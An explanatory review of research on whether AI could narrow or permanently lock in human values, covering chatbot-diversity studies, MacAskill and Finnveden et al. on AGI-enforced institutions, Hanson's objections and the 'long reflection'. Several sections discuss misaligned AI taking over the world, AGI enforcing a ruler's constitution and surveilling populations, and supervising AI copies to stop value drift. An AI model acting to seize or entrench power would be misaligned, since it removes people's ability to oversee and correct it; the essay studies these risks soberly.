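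They then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and had them consult an AI authority about four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the group ended up clustered near one extreme. But language models are a doubtful substitute for people here. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that humans change their beliefs less than language models do, and that human and model belief changes are only weakly correlated.

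Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages that related to morality, politics or religion, and measured their diversity by how widely they were spread across a tree of related ideas. Diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and neither was the main measure.

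The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version may have been better at certain tasks, leading people to ask it a narrower range of questions. People's chatbot messages are also an imperfect guide to what they value.

Later work leaves the question unsettled. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites many studies in which models produce less varied text than people do, and others in which people who use models become more alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined one prominent claim of uniformity. The original study had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, so much of the apparent uniformity came from answering the same question. Different prompting also reliably made the answers more varied. The paper concludes that the published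 evidence fails to show that models lack diversity, not that models are diverse.

People may also counteract the narrowing. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups revised stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups of humans and AI balanced diversity and creativity better. According to *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), whether people would keep supplying new ideas after years of relying on AI is an open empirical question. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) reports that no one has studied the full loop, in which people's more uniform behaviour becomes training data for the next models.

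Values could also become rigid without becoming uniform. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models an assistant that learns a user's past preferences and earns trust by matching them. The user then relies on it more and finds it harder to move on from those preferences. A million people, each with a different assistant, could get stuck on different preferences. Most of this research counts how many views exist, which would not detect this rigidity.

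Experiments suggest that people's views are still fairly easy to move. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans talked with a chatbot that took a partisan side. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations by disagreeing with participants on its own side or agreeing with those on the other. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models shifts people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. An influence that fades so quickly will not shape the long-run future unless something keeps renewing it.

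## How AI could make values permanent

Nobody has yet made a society's values permanent. Rulers die, children never learn exactly what their parents believed, and rivals conquer or outcompete societies that stand still. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these obstacles. AGI is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Because it is software, its owners can copy it exactly and move it to new machines when the old ones wear out, so it need never age or be replaced by a successor with different ideas.

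People could use AGI to make their values last by building agents that share their goals, by specifying the future they want and having an AGI bring it about, or by uploading their own minds to computers. A rival could still overthrow those values, so the danger is greatest if one set of values comes to dominate the world. Hanson quotes MacAskill as writing that conquest "may well be the most likely" way for this to happen.

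### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that AGI could make values permanent. It defines lock-in as the point when the long-run form of some feature of the world goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. Human extinction is one example. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors might have adopted many different values beforehand, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it.

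In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) adopts this definition, which fits the molten glass metaphor less well than his old one. Cold glass cannot bend, but the rulers of a locked-in society might be able to change course and never want to. Lock-in also becomes a matter of degree, since nobody can say exactly how far uncertainty has to fall for an outcome to count as locked in. MacAskill now uses the term only as shorthand for a large amount of path-dependence, which means that a later outcome depends on which of several possible earlier events happened. For example, either the United States or China might come to dominate the world after superintelligence arrives. The dominant country's system of government might keep changing for centuries, yet the distant future could still depend on which country it was.

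Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition does not distinguish a dictator who rashly freezes his current opinions from a society that remains open to argument but has already thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

### Storing values without loss

In "AGI and Lock-In", Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve detailed values without losing any information, and to build institutions that faithfully pursue those values. They think such an institution could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. They are least sure that it would stay faithful to the values it was given.

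Writing preserves values only in outline. Anyone can read the Bible, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about a technology they had never heard of. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was an emulation of a human brain or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders.

Copying errors are easy to prevent. Suppose each stored digit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping between checks. If the institution keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the error rate falls to about 1 in 3,400, and with five copies to about 1 in 100,000. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a meteorite would damage every copy in the same building. The institution would therefore spread its copies around the world, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

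### A constitution with its own enforcer

MacAskill's main example in 2025 is a dominant power that wants to impose a constitution permanently. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It then either lets the AGI run the country or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places. As the working copies learn, it reloads the original to check that their goals have not changed. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret the US Constitution.

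The Fourteenth Amendment kept its wording while its accepted meaning changed, but an AGI interpreter could preserve a law's meaning as well as its wording. The method does not require a world ruler. Two countries could bind themselves by treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI obeyed the treaty.

Error correction does not prevent an AGI from changing its mind. An AGI has to keep learning to be useful, and learning may alter its values if they are mixed up with its beliefs and habits, as they seem to be in humans. Reloading the original AGI only partly solves this, because someone would have to explain new developments to it before it could judge them, and the explanation might sway it.

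Finnveden and colleagues suggest running many copies of the original, giving each one different information and letting them argue. Copies that know less could supervise those that know more, and majority votes would cancel out random drift. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could keep them from hearing it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and even technological progress, so that incoherent values survived because nobody examined them.

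This is a good answer to the problem of drift, but it could have serious drawbacks. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could survive that long even if it stagnated. To last for billions of years, it would need the technology to leave before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Leaving aside hostile aliens, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

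All this assumes that people can give an AGI the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this alignment problem. Aligning human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods because it could ban faster competitors. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, so failure would not keep the future open for humanity.

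Today's language models are weak evidence about how stable an AGI's values would be. Their developers keep retraining and replacing them, whereas an institution seeking lock-in would try to keep one model unchanged. Developers' current choices may still set a precedent. MacAskill told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in February 2026 that the character companies give their models could influence the character of superintelligence.

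### Keeping rivals and rebels out

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. Other regimes have fallen when their own soldiers changed sides. A government that ruled the whole world, and whose soldiers, police and workers were all loyal AI systems, would face neither threat.

The institution could also afford to watch people closely. In 2022, renting roughly enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching one person constantly would have cost around $88,000 a year. That is far too much to spend on everyone, but the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or rival armies, and from escaping into space to found their own civilisation.

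MacAskill thinks that rulers might not need surveillance. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's. A dictator could then fill the world with contented supporters. The same technology could also entrench values in a democracy. If moral progress depends on young people growing up to disagree with their elders, parents who design children to share their own morals would end that progress without meaning to.

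### Hanson's objections

Hanson points out that immortality doesn't lead to rule by one agent. Until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. He adds that immortality doesn't produce stable values either, since people change theirs within a lifetime. Software can last for ever in principle, but in practice it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that an AGI's values would be stored in a separate module that learning could not change.

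An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, supports him on immortality. It indicates that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging, so immortality would mainly help those who could already survive coups and invasions. But the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

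Finnveden and colleagues could reply that their safeguards for stability do not require a separate module for values, because they work by resetting and supervising systems whose values might shift. They could similarly reply that software usually rots because the programs and machines around it change, and that a dominant institution could stop those changes.

But that reply only works if someone achieves dominance, and Hanson doubts that anyone will. He thinks the only scenario in MacAskill's book that could produce such a takeover is "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. MacAskill says slower routes are also possible, but Hanson complains that MacAskill never shows how they would work.

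Without a takeover, values would continue to compete, which is Hanson's other process. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his 2025 essay, similarly suggested that immortal institutions with conflicting values might fight indefinitely, in which case natural selection would continue.

In a 2025 essay, MacAskill says star systems will more likely than not be much easier to defend than to conquer. Attackers would have to cross light years of space in view of the defenders, and a cloud of dust around the target could wreck any ship travelling near the speed of light. The first owners could therefore keep their territory indefinitely. But MacAskill acknowledges that ideas could still spread between owners, so this alone would not fix values. Finnveden and colleagues write that selection between values may weaken if AI systems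 are equally good at winning wars and making money whatever their ultimate goals.

Hanson also expects any power that dominates Earth to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so he doesn't think lock-in would last forever. That matters less than it may seem, because Finnveden and colleagues count lock-in that lasts for millions of years, and one million years is about 200 times as long as recorded history.

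### Ten years at a time

*Persistent Path-Dependence* also describes a way to reach permanence gradually. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their power for only ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extended their life expectancy faster than they aged.

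Doubling the term is not enough to last for ever, however. In a footnote MacAskill treats the regime's survival as a problem in probability. If h(t) is the rate at which the regime risks losing power at time t, the chance that it is still in power at time t is:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

The regime has some chance of surviving for ever only if its yearly risks of losing power add up to a finite total over all future time. This requires the yearly risk to fall faster than 1/t. The table compares two regimes. In both, each term is twice as long as the one before, and the first term carries a 10 per cent risk of losing power.

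| Terms completed | Years in power | Still in power, if every term carries a 10% risk | Still in power, if the risk halves each term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 48% | 81% |
| 20 | about 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |
| no limit | for ever | 0% | 81% |

In the third column, the yearly risk falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the regime is certain to lose power eventually. It still has about a one-in-eight chance of lasting ten million years. The leaders would need to make each term safer than the last to have any chance of permanent rule.

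With gradual entrenchment, no one needs permanent control from the start, but MacAskill's example still begins with a world government, which he expects AI to make more likely. He sees a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will start within ten years. Even a small lead could then become decisive. He also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which put the chance of AGI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100.

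History supports MacAskill's prediction that some people will try to entrench their values. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But Finnveden and colleagues stress that they argue mostly about what is feasible, not what is likely. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals they could never revise, and that most people may reach similar moral views after enough reflection.

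MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, as if that value depended on three equally important coin tosses and one of them landed before 2100. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement and isn't based on a calculation. A reader of the 2022 book could easily have expected a larger fall, because the book warned that this century might settle the entire future.

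He thinks that the American founders may already have achieved lock-in escape velocity. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, some of the founders' values could last for an extremely long time. But the founders could not have foreseen how this would happen, so it would be a poor example of planning for the distant future.

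### Shaping the glass or keeping it soft

If the glass is about to set, people can try to shape it well or keep it soft for longer. In the book, MacAskill favours delay. He recommends centuries of reflection, known as the "long reflection", a safe and stable period for working out what is valuable. The research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), suggests a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years.

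Because of the lock-in paradox, a long reflection would need some fixed rules. MacAskill would protect free speech, encourage diverse cultures and fairly free migration, and perhaps limit how populous any one country could become. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that the last two measures conflict, because MacAskill treats migration as evidence of which societies are better to live in, but a population cap might force the most attractive countries to turn migrants away. The essay also argues that a society without economic growth would think less clearly, because people would compete for a fixed stock of wealth and use moral arguments as weapons. That worry assumes the long reflection would ban growth, which MacAskill does not explicitly propose.

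The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Long reflection* records a more basic objection. Making the world safe enough to reflect would require large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and human enhancement, which are the same decisions people were supposed to postpone.

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, argues that a long reflection could cause the lock-in it is meant to prevent. Many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are too hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take a world government, according to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*. People would grow used to a static world and come to think it proper. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could block this and the regime might last forever. One commenter on the excerpts replied that even this would be better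 than AI destroying humanity. That may be so, but the commenter concedes Hanson's point about lock-in.

MacAskill's later proposals are more modest, and one of them addresses Hanson's point about vetoes. His essay *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. A minority that could have blocked repeal would then have to win a vote to keep the law. Thomas Jefferson proposed something similar, arguing that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

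He thinks expiry dates especially suit decisions that nobody yet knows how to make well, such as what rights to give AI systems and who may use resources in space. A law could also expire after a set amount of computation instead of a number of years, which would make sense if AI caused a century's worth of change in a decade. But an expiry date protects the future only while the law's opponents still have enough power to let it lapse.

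In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) tries to use escape velocity for good. "Viatopia" is his word for a society on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. For example, the country leading in AI might pause development for one month, then decide with better information whether to extend the pause. Or it might host a one-month convention to write a constitution for the world after AGI, and the delegates could adopt a temporary one for a year while they kept negotiating.

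A commenter objected that a series of ever longer constitutions would itself gradually lead to lock-in. The same commenter noted that a ruler has a constant motive to extend his power, whereas people who pause to reflect may change their minds about pausing. Another warned that supporters of faster AI development would see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one. They would have some reason to, since MacAskill presents the possibility of extending the pause as an advantage.

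In the February 2026 interview, MacAskill compared his aim to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which locked in a way of making decisions and left room to experiment. He wants power widely distributed because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views and face too little disagreement to correct them. If governments build superintelligence, he would prefer a coalition of democracies to the United States alone, since several countries are less likely to all become authoritarian than one country is. Wiblin asked whether such a project, which might have to shut down its competitors, would invite the power grab that MacAskill fears. MacAskill agreed there was "a huge tension" and called it his main worry about the idea.
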